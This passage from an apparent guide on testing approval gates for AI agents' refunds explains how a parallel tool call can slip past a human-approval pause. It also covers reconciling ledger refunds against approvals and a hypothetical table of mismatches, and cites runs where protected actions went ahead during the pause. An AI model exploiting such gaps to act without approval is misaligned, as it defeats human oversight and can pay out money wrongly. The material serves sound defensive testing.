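| Parallel branch, but a later step | 0 of 331 |
| After the question, in the same branch | 0 of 363 |

The approval question therefore protected everything after it in its own branch. The danger is that a developer who believes a pause stops the whole agent will put the question in one branch and the refund in another. To test for this, the retailer can have an agent propose a €900 refund and a message to the customer in the same step. If the officer refuses, the customer should receive neither the refund nor a message saying that the money is on its way.

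How often this happens depends on the model and the task. Khan connected four live models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that tend to produce parallel actions. The protected action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. It never did so when a separate gate outside the framework had to permit each action first. Khan wrote that gate, but the result is consistent with the retailer's decision to put its check in the ledger, where the order of events inside a harness doesn't matter.

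### Match every refund to one approval

Tests cover only the paths and faults that somebody thought of. The retailer can find others by reconciling its logs, which means matching each large refund in the ledger to one approval record. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take every new or changed refund above €500 from the ledger. A list from the refund server would leave out the analyst's edits.
2. Find the approval with the same request number.
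3. Check it against the policy: the order, the amount, the approver and the time.
4. Mark the approval as used, so that it can't match another refund.

If two harnesses both number their requests from 1, matching them has to use both the harness and the number. Khan found that a gate that identifies actions by a key alone can mix up separate runs.

Suppose the ledger has 1,204 refunds above the limit for November, and 1,187 of them match. The other 17 might turn out like this:

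| Refunds | What the company finds | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The approvals are in a backup but not in the main log | The log has a gap, and the refunds were in order |
| 4 | Another refund has already used the approval | A retry paid the customer twice |
| 3 | The amount differs from the approved one | Somebody changed the entry after the approval |
| 2 | The approval came after the refund | A path has no gate, and an officer tidied up the record |
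| 1 | The approver had left the finance department | The gate was using an old list of officers |
| 1 | There is no approval anywhere | A path that nobody has drawn yet |

Eleven refunds, or 0.9% of the total, therefore broke the policy. A working gate should leave no violations, so a 99% match rate is not good enough. The one refund with no approval may be the most urgent case, because whoever used that path can probably use it again.

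The fourth step is easy to forget. If the company ran only the other three, each of the four double payments would match an approval that already belonged to another refund. The report would show 1,191 matches, and the customers would keep the extra money.

Matching approvals to refunds, starting from the approvals, is also useful. If the main log has 1,196 approvals for the month, nine have no matching refund. Six of these belong to refunds in the table: the three with changed amounts, the two approved late and the one approved by a former officer. The other three never led to a refund, so three customers may still be waiting for their money.

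Reconciliation won't expose a script that signs with an officer's key, because the records it leaves match. The company can look for signs of one, such as approvals that arrive within a second of the request or while the officer is on holiday, and ask the officers about a random sample of approvals.

### Which changes call for a new test

A test result applies to the programs, versions and settings that the company tested. These changes can make it out of date:

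| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new client, agent, scheduled job or login that can reach the ledger | The path test, then the seven tests on the new path |
| A new or changed tool on a connected server | The path test and the refund model |
| An update to a harness, a developer kit or a protocol | All seven tests |
| A new approval feature, such as remembered answers | The pairwise check and all seven tests |
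| More copies of a server, or a new gateway | The retry and restart tests |
| A new limit or a change in the list of officers | The approved, refused and small refunds |
| A different language model | The test with two actions in the same step |

The last row matters even though the gate doesn't rely on the model, because models differ in the calls they produce. On Khan's ten test tasks, GPT-4o proposed the protected action together with another call in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. A new model could therefore expose a harness fault that the old one rarely triggered.

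Some changes, such as a vendor's automatic update, happen without anyone at the company deciding to make them. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proposes replaying a fixed set of test cases against each gate as the surrounding software changes. If the gate catches fewer bad cases even though its own code is the same, something around it has changed.

The retailer could replay such a set every week. Reconciliation should run every night and finish before the bank pays out in the morning.
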